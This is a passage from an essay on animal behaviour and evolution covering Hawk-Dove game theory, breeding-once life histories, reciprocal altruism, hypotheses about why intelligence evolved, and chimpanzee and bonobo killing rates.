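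When the prize (*V*) is worth more than the loss from an injury (*C*), Hawks take over. With *V* = 12 and *C* = 10, an animal facing a Hawk gets 1 by playing Hawk and 0 by playing Dove. Against a Dove, it gets 12 by playing Hawk and 6 by playing Dove. Hawk is the better strategy against either opponent, so every animal ends up fighting in every contest. They average 1 each, although they would average 6 if they all played Dove.

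More dangerous weapons have the opposite effect. If *V* stays at 4 and *C* rises from 10 to 40, the stable share of Hawks falls from 40 to 10 per cent. Two Hawks then meet in 1 per cent of contests instead of 16, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.8. This agrees with Eibl-Eibesfeldt's observation that all-out fights are most common in species without deadly weapons, though the model does not cover a weapon that kills before the victim can respond. When Maynard Smith and Price raised the chance of injury from a single attack to 90 per cent, striking first was advantageous and Hawk became a stable strategy.

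The harm an injury does also depends on the animal's future chances to breed. An injury can deprive a young male of many breeding seasons, but a male with a single chance to mate loses almost as much by retreating as by being crippled. In the 1973 simulation, Hawk became the best strategy when retreating unhurt carried the same penalty as a serious injury. Raising the penalty for injury to 500 points, to represent a long-lived species with many chances to mate, favoured caution even more strongly. Most apes, elephants and whales are long-lived, which is a reason to expect restraint from them in ordinary disputes.

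The two-strategy game assumes that Doves lose nothing in settling their contests, which overstates how well they do. When neither animal can hurt the other, the one that persists longer wins, and both lose time they could have spent feeding or mating. Maynard Smith and Price showed that no fixed limit on persistence is stable, because an animal prepared to wait slightly longer than the rest would always win. The stable strategy is to give up at random, with the same chance of leaving at each moment. Male dung flies waiting for females at a cowpat leave in roughly this pattern. On average, contestants using this strategy waste as much as the prize is worth, so animals may lose a great deal in disputes even without violence.

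### When rivals can judge each other's strength

Real opponents are seldom equally matched. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a contest in which one animal is larger and has a probability *x* of winning a fight, and both know which of them it is. If the smaller one fights, it can expect to earn

(1 − *x*)*V* − *xC*

With *V* = 4, *C* = 10 and *x* = 0.8, the smaller animal's expected payoff from fighting is −7.2, so it should retreat and get nothing. The stable strategy is to attack when larger and retreat when smaller. An animal that follows it and is larger in half its contests averages 2, the same as in an all-Dove population. Unlike that population, this one can't be invaded by Hawks, because a Hawk also attacks larger rivals and so averages −1.6.

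An animal may do better not to fight even when the prize outweighs the harm of an injury. With *V* = 12 and *C* = 10, equally matched animals always fight, but a smaller animal with a one-in-five chance of winning would lose 5.6 on average by fighting. It would gain from fighting only if the prize were worth more than four times the harm of an injury.

Animals can settle contests by a rule unrelated to strength, such as giving way to whoever arrived first. If every animal follows this rule, one that breaks it meets an owner ready to fight, so the rule can be stable even where owners are no stronger and have no more to gain. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, compared this to tossing a coin. He also described how funnel-web spiders fight over webs. Early in a contest, each spider vibrates the web, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter one retreats.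 Researchers turned likely losers into winners by gluing small lead weights to the spiders' backs.

Serious fights are most likely when rivals are close in strength or cannot tell who is stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker illustrated this with an imaginary butting match where each lost round does more damage than the last. If the stronger animal wins every round, the loser of the first should leave at once. Perfectly matched rivals learn nothing from the first round, and 72 per cent of them should be prepared to continue for four rounds. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, similarly concluded that selection favours short contests when fighting is harmful, each round is informative and the rivals differ greatly in ability.

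Assessment also creates an opportunity to cheat. A mane that makes an animal look bigger will spread if it takes fewer resources than growing a bigger body and rivals can't tell the difference. Selection may then favour rivals that can tell. Maynard Smith and Price argued that an animal may also gain by appearing reckless with rage, since the best response to a Hawk is to retreat, but that others should learn to discount a display that is easy to fake. They suggested that musth, a periodic state of heightened aggression in male elephants, works because the dark fluid that runs down the animal's face is hard to fake.

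This bears on claim B because intelligence may help animals assess their rivals. Better assessment prevents hopeless fights, but it also reveals easy victims. If a rival is asleep, for example, *C* is close to zero and the Hawk-Dove game favours attack. Avoiding hopeless fights also does not take much intelligence, since even a spider can compare weights.

### Breeding once and dying

Animals that die after breeding challenge claim C more directly than animals that fight do. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole compared a species that breeds once and dies with one that breeds every year for ever. He calculated that living on to breed every year was worth no more than adding one offspring to a single litter. *Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) explains why this result is a paradox. An animal that can lay a thousand eggs could surely lay one more, so breeding once should be usual,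 but it is rare.

Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by allowing adults and young to survive at different rates. Suppose that a proportion *s* of young survive their first year, and that a proportion *a* of adults that hold something back survive from one breeding season to the next. Brown University sets out the comparison in two lines, which in these symbols are:

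breeding once: *B*₁ × *s*

breeding repeatedly: *B*₂ × *s* + *a*

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the numbers of eggs laid in a season. The second line has an extra term because the parent itself may still be there next year. Breeding once does better when

*B*₁ − *B*₂ > *a*/*s*

Breeding only once is favoured when the extra offspring it yields exceed adult survival divided by juvenile survival. If 30 per cent of adults survive but only one egg in a thousand produces a surviving young animal, the threshold is 0.3/0.001 = 300 extra eggs. A repeat breeder that lays 1,000 eggs leaves on average one surviving offspring plus 0.3 of a surviving parent, or 1.3 in all, so an animal that breeds only once needs 1,300 eggs to match it. If one egg in ten survived, three extra eggs would be enough to match the repeat breeder. Cole's single extra offspring is the special case in which adults and young survive equally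 well.

The calculation treats a surviving parent as equal to a surviving offspring, since each can breed next year. It therefore values a parent's life only for the parent's future breeding. If a parent is unlikely to reach another season but its young are likely to, it does best to put all its effort into raising them, even if it dies as a result.

Truman Young tested an extended version on two giant lobelias that grow high on Mount Kenya. *Lobelia telekii*, on dry slopes, flowers once and dies, while *Lobelia keniensis*, on wetter ground, flowers repeatedly. For *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias* (1990), Young followed more than a thousand marked plants of each species. About 98 or 99 per cent of adult *L. keniensis* survived each year, but they flowered only about every seven years at the wetter of his two main sites and every 14 years at the drier one. Their chance of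 surviving to flower again was therefore about 92 per cent at the wetter site and 80 per cent at the drier one. By Young's formula, a plant that flowered once would need roughly 12 times as many seeds to compete at the wetter site, but only five times as many at the drier one. The requirement keeps falling as the ground gets drier, which fits the distribution of the two species.

The evidence supports the theory in some groups of animals but not in others. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, counted about 5,000 species, including octopuses, that are reported to breed only once. That is half a per cent of the million named animal species, though the true figure may be higher. Salmon fit Charnov and Schaffer's condition well. The species that make long, exhausting journeys from the sea to the headwaters of rivers have little chance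 of surviving to repeat them. They use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves in breeding, while their repeat-breeding relatives use less than 60 per cent.

Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, do not fit it. They mate for 12 to 14 hours at a time, their immune systems collapse, and all of them die within a few weeks, at less than a year old. Yet females share the same nests and habitat, and some live to breed a second year, so the males do not seem to face an outside danger that would have killed them anyway. Dominant males father the most young and die the fastest. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez conclude that competition to father young favours extreme mating effort even though it kills the males.

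The theory is hard to test directly because nobody can measure how long a salmon would live if it had evolved to put less effort into breeding. Charnov and Schaffer's model also assumes a steady environment. Where most of the young die in some years and not in others, parents that survive to breed again have an advantage that the simple condition leaves out. Hughes argues that breeding once is not a sharp category. Many plants and animals fall between a single fatal effort and a long series of small ones.

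### Helping animals that are not relatives

Hamilton's rule does not explain why an animal would help one it is not related to. In 1971 the American biologist Robert Trivers proposed an explanation he called reciprocal altruism. An animal may gain by helping another, even at some risk or loss to itself, if the other is likely to return the favour. Trivers imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying without help, and a rescuer who runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning. If the two later change places and the favour is returned, each man's total risk of death is about one in ten instead of one in two.

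An animal that accepts help and never returns it does better than one that returns it. Trivers argued that selection would therefore favour helping only if animals met repeatedly, often needed help and could withhold it from cheats. Long lives, stable groups and a good memory for individuals make these conditions easier to meet. His theory gives a reason why intelligence might accompany cooperation, although intelligence can also help an animal to cheat without being caught.

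In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton analysed the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, just as playing Hawk does when *V* exceeds *C*.

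Repetition can change the result. Axelrod had invited researchers to submit computer programs for a tournament, and one of the simplest, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round each time, two Tit for Tat players can expect 30 points each. A player that always defects against Tit for Tat can expect only 14, because it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one. With these payoffs, Tit for Tat is stable as long as the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

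A population in which everyone always defects is also stable, so the analysis does not show that cooperation must evolve. A lone Tit for Tat player averages 9 points against defectors, who average 10 against one another. But if more than one in 21 of the Tit for Tat players' interactions are with each other, they do better than the defectors around them. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that cooperation might begin among relatives, who already have a reason to help each other, and spread from there.

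The model has other weaknesses. If both players know which round is the last, both should defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. One mistake can lead two Tit for Tat players to take turns punishing each other for a long time. In a larger group, a player cannot withhold help from a cheat without withholding it from everyone else. Convincing examples from wild animals are rarer than the theory's popularity suggests, because a favour between familiar neighbours may benefit the helper at once or help a relative.

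Tit for Tat and Retaliator both succeed by retaliating as well as by cooperating. In Axelrod and Hamilton's game the punishment is only a refusal to help, which is not aggression, but Retaliator attacks. Maynard Smith and Price argued that symbolic fighting with no force or other penalty behind it would not be stable, because animals that ignored the symbols would win every dispute. This is the best theoretical support for a weak form of claim A. Where animals compete for things one can take from another, selection is likely to preserve some readiness to fight or punish, even if they seldom use it.

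### The best case for claim C

The strongest argument for claim C starts from the fact that an animal killed before it breeds leaves no offspring, so its death can spread its genes only by helping relatives. Any inherited tendency to avoid predators, find food or heal quickly therefore has an advantage in almost every species. Even salmon that die after spawning spend years escaping seals and larger fish first, and the male antechinus looks after himself for most of his life.

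In Hamilton's model, selection favours dying for siblings only if it saves at least three of them, and few animals often get the chance to do that. The workers that die most readily belong to species in which most individuals hardly breed. A long-lived animal that breeds many times and has few close relatives nearby should usually value its own life highly, because most of its future offspring depend on its survival. If intelligent species tend to live this way, most of their members will usually try to stay alive.

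That is a good reason to expect self-preservation to be common, but claim C is that selection makes individuals put it first. The same animals take risks to mate, feed their young and defend them, and selection favours the risk whenever the gain in inclusive fitness exceeds the loss.

Natural selection also favours aggression only under certain conditions. An animal benefits from fighting when the prize is large, injury would do little to reduce its chances of reproducing, and the loser has nowhere else to go. Some fig wasps meet all three conditions. Their males have no wings and never leave the fig in which they hatched, so a male that retreats from a fight may survive but cannot mate elsewhere. They fight with large jaws, often to the death. These wasps have tiny brains, and selection would still favour fighting if they were more intelligent, unless intelligence gave them some way to find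 mates without fighting.

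## Whether rivalry made animals intelligent: hypotheses since 1966

The best support for Claim B is the theory that intelligence evolved because clever animals outwitted their rivals for food, rank and mates, and so left more young. If this is right, intelligence is a weapon, like antlers, and one might expect the most intelligent species to fight the most. Researchers have argued since 1966 about whether rivalry selected for intelligence, but they have paid much less attention to whether such selection would make intelligent animals fight more.

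### Social life as a problem to solve

The primatologist Alison Jolly opened the debate in 1966 with a paper on the lemurs of Madagascar. Ring-tailed lemurs and sifakas live in groups rather like those of monkeys, but they were much worse than monkeys at learning about objects. Jolly inferred that primates had been social before they were clever, and that living in groups had then favoured intelligence.

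The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey independently reached a similar view in *The social function of intellect* (1976). He was puzzled that apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories, yet he knew of no wild chimpanzee that had needed its full powers of reasoning to get food. Chimpanzees learn even to fish for termites with probes by trial and error or by copying. A researcher who tried it himself could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to push it in. Gorillas seemed to have even less to think about. Humphrey watched them for two months and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play.

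Humphrey found his solution while watching monkeys in a bare concrete cage. They had only one another to explore, and he noticed an infant pestering its mother and a female trying to edge in on another's grooming. Rivals change their tactics in response to an animal's behaviour, unlike a termite mound that a chimpanzee has learned to open, so social life resembles chess, in which a player has to think through the possible replies to each move. Rivals also belong to the same breeding population. If the cleverer ones leave more young, every generation faces cleverer opponents than the last, a process he called a "ratchet". He thought it would stop when scheming took up too much time, because an animal that spends half the day socialising has to be twice as good at finding food in the other half.

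Humphrey proposed that the main role of creative intellect was to "hold society together", which makes his hypothesis weaker support for claim B than it seems. Young apes learn from their elders how to feed themselves, so an animal that wrecks its group by exploiting its members also harms itself. Humphrey also thought that sympathy set social animals apart from chess players, because social animals partly adopt their partners' goals as their own.

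Humphrey's theory predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent. He admitted that wolves seemed less intelligent than their social lives would suggest, and orangutans more so. He also admitted that there was no agreed way to measure intelligence or social complexity.

### Machiavellian intelligence and the neocortex

In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the competitive side of the theory "Machiavellian intelligence". In *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020) summarise the idea that competition within the group for food and mates favours deception, manipulation and political manoeuvring. In one of Byrne and Whiten's best-known cases, a young baboon came across an adult female that had just dug up a corm. He screamed as if she had attacked him, his mother chased the female away, and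 he ate the corm.

If the hypothesis is right, species with more spare brain capacity should deceive more often. Byrne and Nadia Corp tested this in 2004 using fieldworkers' reports of deception. After they adjusted for how much each species had been studied, the volume of the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, predicted how often a species deceived, but group size did not. However, the reports are anecdotes, and the young baboon may simply have learnt that screaming near a female with food gets him the food.

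The anthropologist Robin Dunbar put more weight on cooperation. He argued that primates live in groups mainly for protection and need large brains to keep those groups from falling apart. This task grows quickly with group size, since a group of *n* animals contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten animals make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Dunbar predicted that species with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain would live in larger groups, and in 1992 he reported that they did.

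Later tests support him on some measures of the brain but not on others. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses of primate brains. All six that used the neocortex's size relative to the rest of the brain found a link with social life, but only seven of the fifteen that used relative brain size did. Both researchers have defended the social hypothesis for years. They pooled significance levels rather than effect sizes, and they acknowledge that unreported negative results could have inflated the outcome.

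A correlation between brain size and group size also doesn't show that living in groups made brains larger. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups. Experiments are also inconclusive. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested 96 animals from six species. Those from species with larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one, which suggests a specialised social skill more than general intelligence. But *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) found that total brain size predicted success when it reanalysed a test in which 421 primates from 41 species had to remember which of three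 cups hid a reward. The original study had found no link between success and group size, or between success and any of ten other features of the animals' lives.

Shultz and Dunbar's own comparison of 68 primate genera also suggests a general ability. Deception and alliances tended to occur in the same genera as tool use, innovation and learning from others. If one flexible brain serves all these purposes, its size today is weak evidence about which one it first evolved to serve.

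### The arms race between predators and prey

Harry Jerison, an American psychologist, proposed a different kind of rivalry, between predators and prey, in *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973). Clever predators catch the slower-witted prey, the surviving prey breed cleverer descendants, and the duller predators then starve. Relative brain size should therefore rise in both groups, with the predators slightly ahead. Jerison estimated brain sizes from casts of the insides of fossil skulls, and reported this pattern in North American carnivores and hoofed mammals over tens of millions of years. The palaeontologist Leonard Radinsky later disputed the carnivores' lead. A rise in both groups alone is weaker evidence, because anything else that favoured larger brains in mammals could have produced it.

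Even a well-documented arms race of this kind would not support claim B. Hunting is not aggression, and a deer that gets better at evading wolves has no new reason to attack other deer.

### Conflict with outsiders

Ashton and colleagues argue that research on social intelligence has neglected rivals from outside the group. They call the ability to gain an advantage over such rivals "Napoleonic" intelligence. Outsiders compete for territory, food and mates, and even solitary animals have to deal with them. Animals benefit from remembering where boundaries run, recognising individual neighbours, and drawing conclusions from scent marks that may be out of date. Strangers are more dangerous than neighbours in some species and less dangerous in others, and a troublesome newcomer can become a tolerable neighbour.

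Fights between groups add the problem of comparing numbers, which Ashton and colleagues illustrate with two laws that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised for human battles. When a battle breaks up into duels, a side's strength is its number of fighters multiplied by the ability of each. When several fighters can gang up on one opponent, its strength is the square of that number multiplied by the ability of each. If six animals fight four in duels, each of the four has to be 1.5 times as good a fighter to make the sides equal. If the six can gang up, each of the four has to be 2.25 times as good. Selection may therefore favour animals that can compare numbers. Lions can do this. In a playback experiment, females were less likely to approach the roars of three strangers than the roars of one. This ability can keep them out of fights they would probably lose.

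The hypothesis predicts that animals under more pressure from outsiders will be more intelligent, perhaps especially where they also compete within their groups. So far it is mostly a research programme, and the 2020 paper contains no new data. The studies it cites show that outsiders affect animals' lives and create problems that intelligence could help solve, but they do not show that those problems caused intelligence to evolve. In a companion article, *Napoleonic intelligence and the evolution of big brains*, the same three biologists credit W. D. Hamilton and Richard Alexander with earlier versions of the idea that concerned only humans.

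This hypothesis will be difficult to test because the obvious measures are ambiguous. One study of primate brains took overlapping home ranges as a sign of competition between groups, but Ashton and colleagues note that neighbours may share land because they tolerate each other. Groups that rarely meet may face little pressure from outsiders, or so much that they avoid them. If they are avoiding them, outsiders could select for intelligence even though the groups hardly ever fight.

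### Diet, home range and group size

Other researchers think finding food was the harder problem. Fruit is scattered through a forest and ripens at different times, so a fruit eater has more to remember than a leaf eater. In 2017, Alexandra DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted relative brain size, while group size and other social measures did not. Fruit eaters had brains about a quarter larger than those of leaf eaters of the same body size.

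Shultz and Dunbar consider the diet data in that study unreliable, but they accept that leaf-eating primates tend to have small brains for their bodies. In their interpretation, a rich diet may make a large brain possible without being the reason an animal needs one, because brains use a great deal of energy and fruit supplies more of it than leaves do. On this view, diet could be the better predictor of relative brain size even if social life created the demand for intelligence.

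In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) tested both kinds of explanation together in 83 primates and 85 carnivores. In primates, brain size was consistently linked to diet, and there was some evidence of a link to social life. In carnivores, home range size mattered most and social life had no detectable effect. Bears are especially hard for the social hypothesis to explain, because their brains have grown about as much as those of the far more sociable dog family. The zoo experiment with puzzle boxes also counts against the hypothesis, because group-living carnivores did no better than solitary ones. The asocial brain hypothesis extends this reasoning to solitary animals such as octopuses.

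Different abilities may also have had different causes. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2019), a handbook chapter, argues that social life improved perception, learning and memory in early primates, but that the ability to understand other minds came much later, because ancestral great apes needed to feed more efficiently. If so, understanding other minds may not have evolved for Machiavellian scheming, although it seems to be the skill that scheming requires most.

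The broadest test so far, *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), combined 584 results from 103 studies of animals in 17 taxonomic orders. It found a positive link between sociality and cognition across species, among individuals of the same species, and in how individuals develop. The link was about as strong for tests of cognition as for measures of the brain, and for wild animals as for captive ones. But Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues warn that studies of animal cognition often use small samples and rarely report negative results, which can make a pooled link look stronger than it is. *Does the Post-Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* also points out that most of the research concerns mammals and birds.

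More importantly for claim B, sociality involves more than rivalry. An animal in a larger group has more competitors, but also more allies and more companions to learn from. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, report that Australian magpies in larger groups do better on cognitive tests, but any of these differences could explain the result. A later study of the same birds, *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, examines how aggressive encounters affect a bird's performance during its lifetime, not whether selection made magpies clever because they fight.

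### A model of the human brain

Since correlations leave the causes uncertain, González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a mathematical model of how a human-sized brain could evolve. Each simulated female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her acquire skills, she uses the skills to obtain more energy, and the brain itself consumes energy at a rate taken from measurements of real people. She faces four kinds of challenge:

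| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit for *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% |
| Competition between groups | Two partners against two others | 10% |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting one rival | About 0% |

González-Forero and Gardner tried many mixtures of these challenges, let the pattern of growth evolve under each, and compared the resulting adults with real ones. The mixture in the table produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the 1.31 kilograms of an actual woman's brain.

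The percentages are shares of the challenges an individual faces, and do not mean that cooperation caused 30 per cent of the brain's growth. In the best-fitting version, only the ecological challenges enlarged the brain, while cooperation and between-group competition made it smaller. A partner's skills can substitute for one's own, so an individual that cooperates can save energy by growing a smaller brain. Ashton and colleagues expect something similar in territorial groups, where an animal could rely on others to remember the boundaries.

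In the model, competition between individuals can produce larger brains if learning remains worthwhile as skills increase, but with smaller bodies than ours. Rivals become more skilled too, so the extra brain tissue brings in little extra energy and leaves less for growth. If competition becomes too frequent, growing a brain is no longer advantageous, and individuals breed early instead. Humphrey expected his ratchet to stop when scheming took too much time, but in the model it can stop much sooner because brains use so much energy.

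In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018) welcomed the method but was cautious about the result. He noted that some predictions depend on details such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and that the model leaves out culture. Culture may matter a great deal, because human-sized brains evolve in the model only if young people continue to benefit substantially from learning more, and shared knowledge would give them more to learn. McElreath also saw no clear implications for other species. The model also contains only females competing for energy, so it does not test whether males grew cleverer by competing for mates.

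*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) later extended the model to follow evolution over time. In this version, selection acts directly on fertility, and the brain expands because brain size and fertility develop together under demanding ecological conditions. If this is what happened, the human brain did not evolve for competing with rivals or, in a sense, for thinking.

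### Cooperative breeding

Some researchers trace part of human intelligence to shared childcare. In cooperative breeders, animals other than the parents help to raise the young. Judith Burkart, Sarah Hrdy and Carel van Schaik argued in 2009 that helpers need to be tolerant and attentive to others, and that these traits, added to an ape's intelligence, made humans unusually good at teaching and sharing information. Help also gives a mother more energy to put into slow-growing, large-brained young. The hypothesis predicts that cooperative breeders will do better than their close relatives on social tasks. Its supporters point to marmosets, small South American monkeys that in some experiments gave food to others without getting any themselves.

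Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe criticised the hypothesis in 2015, arguing that good evidence of superior cognition in cooperative breeders was lacking. They also argued that helping may need little intelligence, since a helper can follow a simple rule such as feeding whichever youngster begs. Shultz and Dunbar's comparison supports the critics, because primates that cooperate more in breeding have smaller brains in absolute terms. Among mole-rats, naked mole-rats are the most specialised cooperative breeders and have the smallest brains relative to body size. However, González-Forero and Gardner cite research showing that mammals whose young receive care from others tend to have larger brains. The two findings are compatible if help with childcare provides the energy for large brains but the helpers do not need large brains themselves. Even if intelligence evolved through cooperative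 breeding, intelligent animals would not necessarily be peaceful. Meerkats breed cooperatively, yet dominant females often kill the pups of subordinates.

### From rivalry to fighting

Rivalry remains a plausible cause of intelligence in some species, though probably not the only one or always the main one. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) themselves wrote that every major hypothesis about primate brains has sound evidence behind it. Even if rivalry had been the main cause everywhere, whether intelligent animals would fight more would depend on the kind of rivalry. Where strength settles contests, selection favours strength. Bull elephant seals, for example, fight savagely over females and have evolved to be enormous. Intelligence is most useful where a weaker animal can win by other means, many of which replace fighting.

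An alliance can make injury more or less likely, as the Hawk-Dove game shows. If winning adds 4 points and an injury subtracts 10, an animal that fights an equal rival averages −3. If an ally raises its chance of winning to 95 per cent, it averages 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3, and attacking becomes worthwhile. The lone rival can now expect −9.3 from a fight and should leave. Nobody gets hurt if it sees the allies coming and has somewhere to go, but if they surprise or corner it, they can make a serious attack with little risk to themselves. Even a retreat without injury involves a threat, which counts as aggression, so alliances may reduce injuries more than they reduce aggression. Alliances also have uses besides fighting. *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness*, a study of wild birds of the crow family, cites evidence that animals of many kinds survive longer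 or breed more successfully when they have strong social bonds.

Deception usually depends on avoiding a fight. Geladas, which are monkeys related to baboons, live in units led by one male. Aliza le Roux and colleagues reported in 2013 that when a female mated with another male, the pair called less than usual and tended to mate when the leader was some distance away. A male strong enough to beat the leader would not have needed to hide. But deception can also provoke attacks. Leaders punished such matings, and the young baboon that wanted the corm got it by provoking his mother to act aggressively toward another baboon.

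Intelligence may also help animals restrain themselves. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, found that Japanese macaques who were better connected in their group's grooming network did better on a test of inhibitory control, though not on other cognitive tests. Animals that can hold back may make better companions, or living among many companions may teach them to hold back. In either case, intelligence would give them an advantage in social competition unrelated to winning fights.

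Reconciliation is a less convincing substitute. Many primates groom or embrace soon after a fight, which makes another attack less likely, but they can only reconcile once they have fought. Shultz and Dunbar left reconciliation out of their comparison because it varied too little between primate species, so it can hardly explain why some are more peaceful than others. Goats reconcile too, which suggests that it does not take exceptional intelligence. Reconciliation might even encourage fighting, because an animal that can repair a useful relationship after attacking a companion has less to lose. In the Hawk-Dove game, reducing the harm of a fight from 10 to 8 raises the stable share of Hawks from 40 to 50 per cent.

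A defender of claim B could reply that intelligence can go with aggression without causing it. Where competition is fierce, selection might favour both cunning and a readiness to attack, making the cleverest species among the most violent. That is possible only if cunning adds to violence more often than it replaces it. Researchers cannot tell which happens more often from group size, diet and brain volume. They have to count fights or compare how often different species kill their own kind.

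## Chimpanzees and bonobos, from Gombe to 2026

One way to test whether intelligence brings violence with it is to compare two species that are about equally intelligent, such as chimpanzees and bonobos. Their ancestors split between one and two million years ago, and the Congo River now separates them. Both live in communities that break up into small parties during the day and later rejoin. In laboratory tests, chimpanzees tend to do better with tools and bonobos with social cues, but neither is clearly more intelligent overall. Deaner's ranking of primates doesn't separate them because it compared genera, and both species belong to the genus *Pan*. If intelligence determined how aggressive a species was, the two should be much alike, but for decades most people who wrote about them thought they were opposites.

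### The killings at Gombe

The British primatologist Jane Goodall began watching chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, in 1960, and for years she thought them more peaceful than people. In the early 1970s the community she was studying split in two, the Kasekela group in the north and the smaller Kahama group in the south. In January 1974 a party from Kasekela found a Kahama male, Godi, feeding alone. They held him down and beat and bit him for about ten minutes, and nobody saw him again. More attacks followed, and the attackers had known their victims for most of their lives. By the end of 1977 all the adult males of Kahama were dead or missing. Goodall called the conflict the Four-Year War.

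It was hard to tell whether this behaviour was normal, because Goodall's team had been handing out bananas to bring the chimpanzees into view. Margaret Power argued in 1991 that the way the researchers rationed the food had frustrated the animals and changed their whole society. She had some reason to suspect this, since Richard Wrangham had found in 1974 that Gombe's chimpanzees and baboons were more aggressive in the feeding area than when they foraged elsewhere. But Power also blamed the feeding for much else, including male dominance, territorial behaviour, closed groups and the hunting of monkeys. In *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check* (Horgan, 2014), Michael Wilson and other primatologists pointed out that chimpanzees never fed by people do all of these things and also kill their neighbours.

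### The comparison of 2014

That reply defended a study in which thirty primatologists had pooled their records. *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) covered 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a combined 426 years, and four bonobo communities, observed for a combined 92. Fieldworkers had seen 58 killings among the chimpanzees, inferred another 41 from strong evidence and suspected 53 more. These 152 observed, inferred and suspected killings were spread over 15 of the 18 communities. The fieldworkers recorded one suspected killing among the bonobos.

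Wilson and colleagues used these records to test two explanations. If killing is a by-product of human activities such as feeding, hunting and deforestation, it should be most common where people have disturbed the animals most. If it is an adaptive strategy, meaning killers tend to leave more descendants, males should do most of it, the victims should mostly be outsiders, and the attackers should attack when they are almost certain to win.

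The test used three variables for human impact: whether people had fed the community, the size of the protected area, and a disturbance score that each site's director gave independently. For the adaptive explanation, it used the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the chimpanzees were eastern or western. Wilson and colleagues compared 16 models, and the best contained only the number of males and the density. It had 6.8 times as much support as the model with the three human variables, none of which had a clear effect. The killing rate was highest at Ngogo, in Uganda, where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees. There were no killings at Bossou, in Guinea, the site that people had altered most.

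Eighteen communities is a small sample for this test, and the results depended on which data were included. Without Ngogo, only population density still had a clear effect. When the suspected killings or the bonobos were added, only the number of males had a clear effect. The human-impact model was also one of the five that the data could not rule out.

The pattern of attackers and victims is better evidence. Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers whose sex was known. Of the 99 observed or inferred victims, 62 belonged to another community, even though chimpanzees see their own companions every day and seldom meet outsiders. At one site, Kanyawara, chimpanzees met outsiders on about 2 per cent of the days researchers followed them. In attacks between communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. Chimpanzees that were merely frustrated would presumably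 attack whoever was nearest, and would not wait until they had such a large advantage in numbers.

### Ferguson's objections

Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist at Rutgers University, answered in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive* that the three human variables were too crude to detect what people had done. Disturbance can help chimpanzees as well as harm them. At Budongo, in Uganda, early logging improved the food supply because the trees that grew back bore more food than the hardwoods they replaced. Later logging seems only to have done damage. A four-point scale of habitat disturbance cannot show whether the disturbance helped or harmed the chimpanzees. Population density can also depend on human activity, because people who clear the surrounding land may crowd more chimpanzees into what is left. Ferguson preferred to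 reconstruct the history of each site in detail.

He also objected that most of the deaths occurred in just a few years. Observers had seen or inferred 29 killings between communities, excluding infants. Seven took place at Gombe between 1973 and 1977, and ten at Ngogo between 2002 and 2006. Those ten years account for 59 per cent of the total, at 1.7 killings a year, compared with 0.03 a year over the other 416 years of observation.

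Ferguson also challenged the theory that male chimpanzees kill outsiders whenever they safely can, so that neighbouring communities will have fewer fighters. In a second reply, which Horgan published as *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are “Adaptive”*, he set aside the nine most violent years at the two sites. In the remaining 417 years of observation, chimpanzees killed nine weaned males from other communities and eight from their own, a net gain of one male over their neighbours. Including infants known to be male changes that to a net loss of three. Adding back the violent years gives a net gain of nine males in 426 years, or one every 47 years.

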